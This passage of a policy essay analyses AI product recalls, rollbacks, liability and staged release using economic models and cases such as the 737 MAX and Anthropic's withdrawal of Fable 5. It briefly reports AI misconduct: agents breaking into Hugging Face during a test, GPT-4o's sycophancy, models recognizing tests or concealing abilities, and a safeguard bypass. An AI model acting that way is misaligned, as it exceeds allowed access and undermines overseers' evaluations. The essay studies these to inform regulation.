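Withdrawing a product can itself do harm once people rely on it, which is one form of the entrenchment that Collingridge described. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, three days after Fable 5's public launch, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026). 商傳媒's *AI模型遭美國政府勒令下架 揭露數據安全隱憂* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check each user's nationality immediately.

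*Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic believed the government had ordered the shutdown because someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company considered the order disproportionate, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026). Customers had no time to prepare, and the security company Snyk concluded that businesses need a second model to fall back on. That would also make regulators' decisions easier, because a suspension does less harm when users have an alternative.

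Some users become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

People can keep using their copies of an open-weight model after it is withdrawn. An authority can only order websites to stop offering the model and businesses to stop using it. Recalls of physical products are incomplete too. In American car recalls, owners have typically left about a third of the cars unrepaired, even though the authorities know who owns them.

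### Repairs that introduce new faults

In November 2018, a Boeing official told pilots that the company would finish its changes to MCAS in about six weeks. The FAA did not let the 737 MAX fly again until November 2020. After the grounding, reviewers identified seven safety issues that had contributed to the crashes, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). In January 2020, Boeing's revised software prevented the flight computers on a test aircraft from starting properly, a fault that had not appeared in simulators. In April, Boeing announced another update to fix two more problems, one of which could have moved the tail controls without the pilot's command, as MCAS had done.

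A rushed update to the Boeing 737 MAX's software might have replaced one danger with another. Retraining an AI model to remove one behavior can likewise change others, and the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was itself meant as an improvement. It is usually safer to go back to a version with a known record while the company tests the repair. The MAX had no earlier version of the software to go back to, so grounding the planes served the same purpose.

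### Regulators without the power or the staff

Some regulators can't order the measure they want. The FDA has no general power to order a drug recall, so it usually has to persuade the manufacturer to recall the drug. Under SB 53, California can seek penalties from an AI developer but cannot make it withdraw a model. The federal government used export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though these controls exist to keep technology away from foreigners. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that the order raised doubts about how the United States will police the most powerful systems. A law written for dangerous models could have let officials require better safeguards while both Americans and foreigners kept some access.

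Legal power is not enough if the regulator depends on the company for expertise. The FAA could have grounded the 737 MAX at any time, but it had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff, and Boeing brought it the decisive evidence in March 2019. When the agency recertified the aircraft, it checked the design changes itself. An AI regulator without enough engineers of its own would similarly have to ask a developer whether to withdraw that developer's model.

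### Deciding before release

Agreeing on when to withdraw a product is easier before anyone depends on it, so a trigger can be set in advance. Suppose an unwanted behavior normally appears in 20 of every 100,000 replies, and a company promises to restore the previous version if it finds 40 or more cases in a sample of 100,000. If the rate hasn't changed, chance alone will cause a false alarm in about 1 sample in 19,000, or about once every two years with hourly samples. If the rate has tripled, a single sample will set off the trigger more than 99% of the time.

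Stock exchanges have used binding triggers for decades. The FAA had a numerical guideline for acceptable risk in 2019, but exceeding it did not automatically ground a plane, and managers could set aside an estimate they thought premature. AI companies' safety frameworks also contain triggers, but most are based on what a model can do, not on harm after release. A company can also abandon a voluntary trigger, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The main weakness of triggers is that they depend on measuring the right thing. A trigger for fabricated facts would not have caught sycophancy, although one based on a sudden rise in complaints might have.

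Lee and colleagues also suggest clearances for AI devices that expire unless the company produces confirmatory data. Delay would then end the company's permission to sell, whereas in the Makena case it extended sales. Similarly, the European Union already gives some medicines conditional approvals that must be renewed every year. In September 2023, EMA's experts first recommended against renewing the approval for Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, because studies had failed to confirm that it worked. Patients' families fought to keep it, and the European Commission did not end the approval until March 2025. This took eighteen months, less than the two and a half years the FDA needed for Makena, but an expiry date evidently doesn't remove the pressure to extend an approval.

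Regulators could also require developers to keep an earlier version of each model ready for use. OpenAI did this voluntarily with GPT-4o, and it worked, but none of the main AI laws appears to require it. The cost would be modest for a company that already stores its old models, though the company would need enough computers to run one for all its users at short notice. An old version may contain security flaws that the new one fixed, so the company would have to keep testing and repairing it. Customers' software may also rely on features that the old version lacks, and customers would discover this in time only if they had practiced switching back.

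## Choosing and combining the forms

If a developer keeps an earlier version of its model ready to restore, a regulator can ask for less testing before release, because a mistake will do less damage. One form of regulation can often make up for another's weakness like this, so governments mostly have to decide how much of each to use. The economic theory of that choice began with a simpler comparison between liability and rules that apply in advance.

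### Liability or rules in advance

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether the company or the regulator knows more about the danger, whether the company could pay for all the harm, how likely victims are to sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when someone cuts down a tree beside a neighbor's garage. That person knows more about the tree than any official, can probably pay for a garage, and can't plausibly deny having hit it. Rules set in advance work better for a factory that releases a carcinogen. The victims fall ill decades later and may never learn why, the damage may exceed the factory's assets, and a government toxicologist may understand the chemical better than the owner does. Liability is often cheaper to run, because courts act only after an accident,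 while inspectors also have to visit companies that never hurt anyone.

For AI, these considerations conflict. A developer usually knows more about its model than any agency does, which favors liability. But people often can't tell that a model contributed to their injury, and the worst harms would exceed any company's assets. Both of these problems favor rules set in advance.

### Using both

Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had already shown why a government might want both liability and regulation. In the paper's numerical example, a company that spends x dollars on care reduces its chance of an accident to e^(−x/10). An accident would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Each company knows the harm its own accident would cause, h, but the regulator knows only that the average is $55,000.

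The ideal spending for a company that could cause harm h is 10 × ln(h/10), which is about $69 for the least dangerous company and $92 for the most dangerous. A regulator who can't tell companies apart has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is $86, which is right for the average company but too strict for safer ones and too lax for more dangerous ones. Under liability, companies adjust to their own risk, but not fully. A company with assets y and a probability q of being sued behaves as if the harm were q times h or q times y, whichever is smaller.

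| Each company's assets and chance of being sued | Better method on its own | Best standard if both apply |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86 |

When companies have at least $70,000, combining a standard with liability works better than using either alone. The standard can then be lower than $86, because the prospect of paying damages leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. When companies have only $60,000 and victims sue half the time, liability adds nothing because it is too weak to make any company exceed the standard.

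Shavell also considered a danger that the regulator understands and the companies don't. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best standard rises from $70 to $81 if the danger is greater than companies expect, and can fall to zero if it is smaller. Neither version of the model covers a danger that nobody knows about, and both assume that companies know exactly how much safety their spending buys. The model therefore fits unknown kinds of harm poorly, though its main lesson, that standards must be stricter when liability is weaker, probably still holds.

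### Courts that companies cannot predict

Under a negligence rule, even a company that can pay damages in full has to guess how much care a court will later demand. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) showed that this uncertainty can lead companies to take too little care or too much.

Suppose a company can spend $2 million, $3 million or $4 million on safety. If courts are fairly predictable, they will reject $2 million as too little, accept $4 million, and be equally likely to accept or reject $3 million. If the courts are unpredictable, the company has a 50% chance of losing in court no matter how much it spends.

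| Spending on safety | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Company's cost, fairly predictable courts | Company's cost, unpredictable courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | $4.5m | $6.5m | $6.5m | $4.25m |
| $3m | $3m | $6m | $4.5m | $4.5m |
| $4m | $2.5m | $6.5m | $4m | $5.25m |

Society does best if the company spends $3 million on care. If courts are fairly predictable, the company spends $4 million, because the extra million removes any chance of losing in court. If courts are unpredictable, it spends $2 million, because more care hardly improves its chances.

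A regulatory minimum helps when companies would otherwise take too little care, but it makes the problem worse when they already take too much. Kolstad and colleagues add that the minimum should usually be lower than the ideal level of care. Companies expect courts to demand at least the minimum and perhaps more, so raising the minimum also increases what they spend beyond it.

Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering, then a new technology, as their example of an unpredictable legal standard, and contrasted it with familiar car accidents. AI is now in a similar position because courts have decided few cases about what a careful developer does. That supports a regulatory minimum for now, though the argument for it should weaken as courts decide more cases. But Kolstad and colleagues assume that the regulator sets and enforces the minimum without error, which is optimistic for a technology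 that neither regulators nor courts understand.

### When compliance should reduce liability

A company that has met every standard may still face a lawsuit, and it will often argue that compliance should protect it. American law is inconsistent on this. The Supreme Court has held that FDA approval can shield makers of medical devices from liability but not makers of drugs.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that regulation can keep mistakes by courts from deterring useful activity. Suppose a safe product would bring society $10 million in benefits but earn its maker only $4 million. If the maker expects courts to mistakenly award $5 million against it, it won't sell the product, and society will lose the benefits. A regulator can prevent this loss by examining the product beforehand and limiting the maker's liability.

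Whether the limit on liability should be zero depends on what happens when the regulator wrongly approves an unsafe product. Compliance should remove liability altogether if even a carelessly made product does more good than harm, as may be true of some vaccines. Otherwise, compliance should only reduce liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer give the example of airline maintenance, because the benefits of flying don't outweigh the harm from badly maintained planes.

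Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where companies and regulators keep learning about a product. They recommend lifting liability when a product benefits the public much more than its maker, and note that several governments did so for COVID-19 vaccines. They also find that existing practice roughly follows this pattern. Liability is important for ordinary products, which rarely need advance approval, and rare for drugs, which must pass trials, with aircraft in between.

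For frontier AI models, the argument supports at most a reduction in liability. A model may benefit the public far more than it benefits its developer, but a careless release of a very capable one could do more harm than good. The argument also requires a regulator that is fairly good at telling safe products from unsafe ones, and the regulator would now have to rely on tests that some models can recognize as tests. These problems count against the more generous versions of Scherer's proposal to limit liability for certified systems.

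### Developers who do not expect harm

Developers may also sincerely disagree with the regulator about the danger. Suppose a product is worth $30 million and could cause $1 billion of harm. The developer thinks the chance of that harm is 1% and expects to pay $10 million in damages, so it releases the product. The regulator thinks the chance is 5%, or $50 million in expected harm, and would not release it. Making the developer pay for all the harm doesn't settle the disagreement, because the developer doesn't expect to pay much.

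Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on expected harm could correct for this only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and developers would misstate their beliefs to pay less. In their model, the best policy for a risky product is a limited release, followed by approval or withdrawal depending on the results. This works whatever the developer believes, even if the developer couldn't pay for the harm. If nobody can undo a release, a trial has no use in the model, and the regulator should allow only products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm.

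This is a strong argument for staged release, though it assumes that society should act on the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's estimate of 1% is correct, a regulator who relies on 5% will hold back a good product. A limited release at least produces evidence that could change either side's mind.

Combining forms can also backfire. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a company that can use some of its resources to investigate its product's dangers, but doing so lowers its chance of finishing the product. In the model, the company has no reason to investigate under the fines and bans that lead a regulator to make the best decisions after release. If the regulator allows products whose dangers are unknown, discovering a danger only brings a fine. If it bans them and fines known dangers as heavily as possible, the company can avoid the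 ban by investigating but will keep no profit.

One remedy in the model is to limit the fines, which resembles the safe harbor that GovAI recommends for incident reports. Another is to have the regulator investigate. Figueroa and colleagues would have whichever side can investigate more cheaply do so, for example regulators in aerospace and companies in digital platforms. For frontier AI, both sides seem to face high costs, since developers need the same scarce researchers to build models and few governments employ enough of them. When costs are high for both, Figueroa and colleagues recommend that the two sides share the work.

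### The cost of learning from harm

Liability and post-market surveillance both depend on learning from harm, which is acceptable if little harm happens in the meantime. A simple estimate is:

loss = failure rate × uses per day × days to detect and correct × loss per failure

Suppose a product fails once in 50,000 uses, people use it a million times a day, and each failure does $10,000 of harm. If the company needs ten days to discover and correct the fault, there will be 200 failures and $2 million of harm. If a test that would have found the fault costs $5 million, it is cheaper to release the product and compensate the victims, assuming that money can repair the harm.

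Each form of regulation mainly reduces a different factor in the loss estimate. Standards reduce the failure rate, staged release reduces the number of uses, incident reports and rollbacks reduce the number of days, and limits on what a product can reach reduce the loss per failure. Because the factors are multiplied together, halving any one halves the total loss, so a regulator can start with whichever is cheapest to reduce.

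The number of days probably varies most. OpenAI took a few days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, whereas Vioxx stayed on sale for four years after a trial linked it to heart attacks. With a four-year delay, the product in the example would fail 29,200 times and cost $292 million. Harms that appear slowly cause the same problem even if everyone reacts at once. If injuries take two years to appear, the product will already have caused about 14,600 of them when doctors see the first.

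When the kind of harm is unknown, a regulator can still make the estimate by taking a failure rate and a delay from similar products. The result will be rough, but it may show whether the likely loss is closer to $2 million or $2 billion.

The estimate isn't reassuring when one failure would be catastrophic, because learning from harm requires at least one failure. In the example, a regulator who acted immediately after the first failure would prevent the other 199 and reduce the loss from $2 million to $10,000. But if the first failure kills a million people, acting immediately afterwards can't prevent those deaths.

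The average is also misleading for rare disasters. Suppose a model enables a $1 trillion disaster once in 10 billion uses. Over ten days with a million uses a day, the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000, so the expected loss is $1 billion, but the actual loss will be either nothing or $1 trillion. Ten days without a disaster provide almost no evidence about whether one will happen later. By the rule of three, it would take 30 billion uses without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10 billion.

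Irreversible harm may continue indefinitely. For example, if a company has published a model's weights, people can keep misusing the model long after everybody knows about the danger.

### Keeping options open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is a better guide to irreversible decisions. It examines whether to develop land when the development can't be undone and people will learn more about its consequences over time. The chance to learn is an extra reason to wait. The OECD calls this *quasi-option value*, the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

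Suppose a product has a 90% chance of bringing $100 million in benefits and a 10% chance of causing $500 million in harm, and that nobody can withdraw it after release. Releasing it now is worth $40 million on average. Suppose also that researchers will know in a year whether it is harmful, and that a year's delay would reduce the benefits to $90 million. A regulator who waits can approve the product only if it is safe, which is worth $81 million on average. Waiting is worth more because avoiding a 10% chance of losing $500 million saves $50 million on average, while the delay costs only $9 million.

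Immediate release becomes slightly better than waiting if the company can withdraw the product after a year with only $50 million of harm done. Releasing immediately would then be worth $85 million on average.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If people can learn about a product only by using it, they learn nothing by waiting. This is partly why economists who model AI disagree. Guerreiro and colleagues describe one model in which society learns about the danger as time passes, which favors delay, and another in which it learns from using AI, which favors faster adoption if people can reverse it. In practice, both kinds of learning happen. A small, reversible release provides much of the information without committing the company to a full release.

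People who dislike a technology can use this argument to defend almost any prohibition, since almost any product might do irreversible harm and more information might always arrive. Doing the arithmetic provides some protection. If the chance of the $500 million harm is 1% instead of 10%, the information is worth only $5 million and the delay costs $9.9 million, so the regulator should approve the product now. But somebody has to estimate that chance, and for an unknown kind of harm there is no record to base the estimate on. The argument can therefore clarify a disagreement without resolving it.

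Prohibitions can also do irreversible harm. A patient may die waiting for a drug that is later approved, and the OECD notes that the costs of a policy may be as irreversible as the damage it prevents. Bans imposed without proof of harm have a mixed record. Figueroa and colleagues count the American ban on cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, as a mistake, because countries that allowed it found little evidence of harm. They count the phasing out of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, as a success.

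*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that precaution can pass a cost-benefit test when harm spreads from one system to another. The cost of waiting then grows exponentially, while the cost of a restriction grows in proportion to its length. If a harm doubles every week, ten weeks of delay make it 1,024 times as large, whereas a ten-week restriction costs about ten times as much as a one-week restriction. This is why governments close borders early in a pandemic or not at all. The argument is sound for harms that do spread, such as a fault in a model that controls connected infrastructure, but the paper leaves open which AI systems can cause such harms.

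A regulator who restricts a technology because of option value should be able to say how the harm could become irreversible, what information would settle the question, and when that information should arrive. The restriction should also expire on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it, so that waiting for information doesn't become a permanent ban.

### The four forms compared

The table covers the usual case for each form. Monitoring includes the power to correct or withdraw a product.

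| | Standards | Staged release | Monitoring | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight needed | Much for design standards, a measurable goal for performance standards, less for management-based rules | What result should stop the release, and how long harm may take to appear | Little about the harm itself, but a way to notice it | Enough to expect some harm, or to think a search worthwhile |
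| Who must have it | The regulator, or the company under management-based rules | Whoever designs the stages | Nobody in advance, but users, doctors or victims must later suspect the product | The company, and later the court |
| Speed | Acts before harm, but can take years to write | Acts before most people are exposed | From hours to years after the first harm | Can influence the company before release, but pays victims years later |
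| Dependence on the developer's assets | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Unknown kinds of harm | Poor, except for limits on damage | Good if the harm is quick and the early users are typical | Good if the harm is noticeable | Weak, unless the company expects surprises |
| Slow harms | Fair if the harm is known | Poor | Fair with long-term records | Poor, since the company may be gone and the cause hard to prove |
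| Irreversible harms | Good if the harm is known | Limits the number of victims, but one failure may be too many | Poor | Poor if the company can't pay |

No form of regulation works well against harms that are unknown, slow and irreversible. Regulators can at best limit how many people are exposed, keep records for a long time and preserve a way to stop. The mixes below are for three products with different combinations of harms.

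### A consumer chatbot

A chatbot's developer can correct most faults quickly, and most single failures are small, but people may use the chatbot a billion times a day. If one answer in 10 million causes $100,000 of harm, 100 answers a day will cause $10 million of harm. The total will be $30 million if the developer corrects the fault in three days and $300 million if it takes thirty. Speed of correction is therefore the best target for regulation, and requiring a government license for every update would probably delay corrections more than it improved safety.

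The developer would have to register forecasts for known kinds of misbehavior before release, search real conversations for new kinds, and publish the results of both. Each major update would first go to 1% of users for a week, or 70 million uses. If nobody saw a particular failure in that time, the rule of three would put its rate below about 1 in 23 million, as long as people could recognize it. The first users should include some of the people most likely to be harmed, with their consent. The developer would have to keep the previous version ready and return to it if harmful answers or serious complaints rose above a preset level.

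None of this would reveal an effect that takes years to appear, such as growing dependence on the chatbot. An independent body could look for such effects by following several thousand users and comparing them with similar people who don't use it. The two groups might still differ in ways the researchers can't measure, but the study would at least include events outside the chatbot conversations.

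Liability is the hardest part to settle. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) warns that the rule could leave the people it protects worse off if it makes insuring against injury much more expensive. For bad advice, negligence seems the better rule, as long as courts treat failing to run a worthwhile test as careless. A start-up that sells medical advice should also have to carry insurance, since it may have few assets to pay claims.

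OpenAI's forecasts and its GPT-4o rollback are direct evidence that the testing and the quick correction are feasible, but they come from only one company. The size of the first group, the threshold for a rollback and the choice of negligence as the liability standard are matters of judgment.

### A driverless car

Driverless cars mostly injure people in collisions, which the police and insurers already count, so a performance standard is practical. It should apply separately to each type of road so that safe driving in cities can't hide danger on freeways. It should also start with injuries rather than deaths, because deaths are rarer and take more miles to measure. A company would need 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles. If human drivers injure someone about once per million miles, the company would need only 3 million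 miles without an injury to show that its cars do better.

California's permit system is a good model for the stages, since it lets the state withdraw permission for one condition, as it did for Waymo on freeways. The state should treat a large increase in the number of cars as a new stage, because some failures appear only when many cars need help at once. Companies would report near misses as well as crashes. They would also send software updates to a few cars first, because a faulty update sent to every car could cause thousands of crashes on the same day.

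Strict liability with compulsory insurance suits driverless cars because crashes are easy to notice, the company controls the driving, and insurers can build up a record. Pedestrians never agreed to the risk and can do little to reduce it. A company that meets the standard should still be liable, because a badly maintained fleet, like a badly maintained airliner, probably does more harm than good.

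In Chen and Hua's model in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, making companies pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can improve welfare, even if it reduces research, because it discourages them from giving the AI too much control. It would be premature to rely on this result while human drivers may be more dangerous than the cars that would replace them. Chen and Hua also recognize that full liability is impractical for a rare large-scale disaster, which is another reason to release updates gradually.

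This design has the best evidence of the three, because people have counted crashes for decades and California has tried most of it. Evidence can show how safe the cars are compared with human drivers, but not how much safer they should have to be. A government that demands perfection will keep people relying on human drivers for longer, even after the cars have become safer.

### A frontier model that could cause mass harm

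For a model that might help someone kill thousands of people, learning from harm is the wrong approach, and no company could pay the damages. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that public institutions or credibly neutral experts urgently need the power to check that frontier developers investigate and reduce their models' risks. The theory mostly supports this. Kolstad and colleagues suggest relying on regulation alone when victims have no chance of suing successfully. They think this may be the case when a harm is very new and people suspect it could be catastrophic.

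A developer would need a permit before giving such a model access to tools or the internet, even for an internal test. To get one, the developer would have to limit what the model can reach and protect its weights from theft, neither of which requires predicting what the model will do. Independent evaluators would then test the model, with access to its reasoning and enough time to do the work. If they found no unacceptable danger, the developer could offer the model to a small group of vetted users. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it gave its Claude Mythos model a limited release called Project Glasswing.

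The regulator would also need the power to suspend a model without proof of harm. Figueroa and colleagues support this power when the expected harm is very large. In their model, the threat of such a ban gives a company a reason to investigate, but the heaviest possible fines for known dangers remove it. A company that promptly reports a danger in its own model should therefore face a smaller penalty than one that hides it. Evaluators should not have to depend on the developer for evidence. Developers would have to report near misses immediately, because these are the only incidents from which anyone can safely learn about mass harm.

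Liability would supplement the other forms of regulation. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, wants developers of the most powerful systems to be strictly liable for catastrophic harm (Tsalidis (2026), *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*). This would make developers more careful, but harm beyond what their assets could cover would give them no further incentive. An essay in Noema recommends holding developers liable when a smaller harm reveals a danger too large to insure, as in Weil's proposal for punitive damages.

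Requiring permission is slow and expensive, as the history of drug approval shows. No record can establish whether a model is dangerous enough to justify the delay and expense, so the decision to require permission rests mainly on judgment. To limit both, the law should require permission only for models that tests suggest could be this dangerous, set a deadline for each review, and fund enough staff to meet it.

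Other parts of the design have better support. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which is direct evidence that controls should start before release. The evaluators who had three days with GPT-6 Astra said the short time limited their conclusions, which supports a longer review. There is less evidence about whether independent evaluators would detect a dangerous ability that a model conceals.

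The regulator should be most cautious about letting a company publish a model's weights, because published weights can never be recalled. Refusing would deprive outside researchers and small companies of a model they could study and adapt for themselves, but the regulator could still allow publication later, when it learns more.
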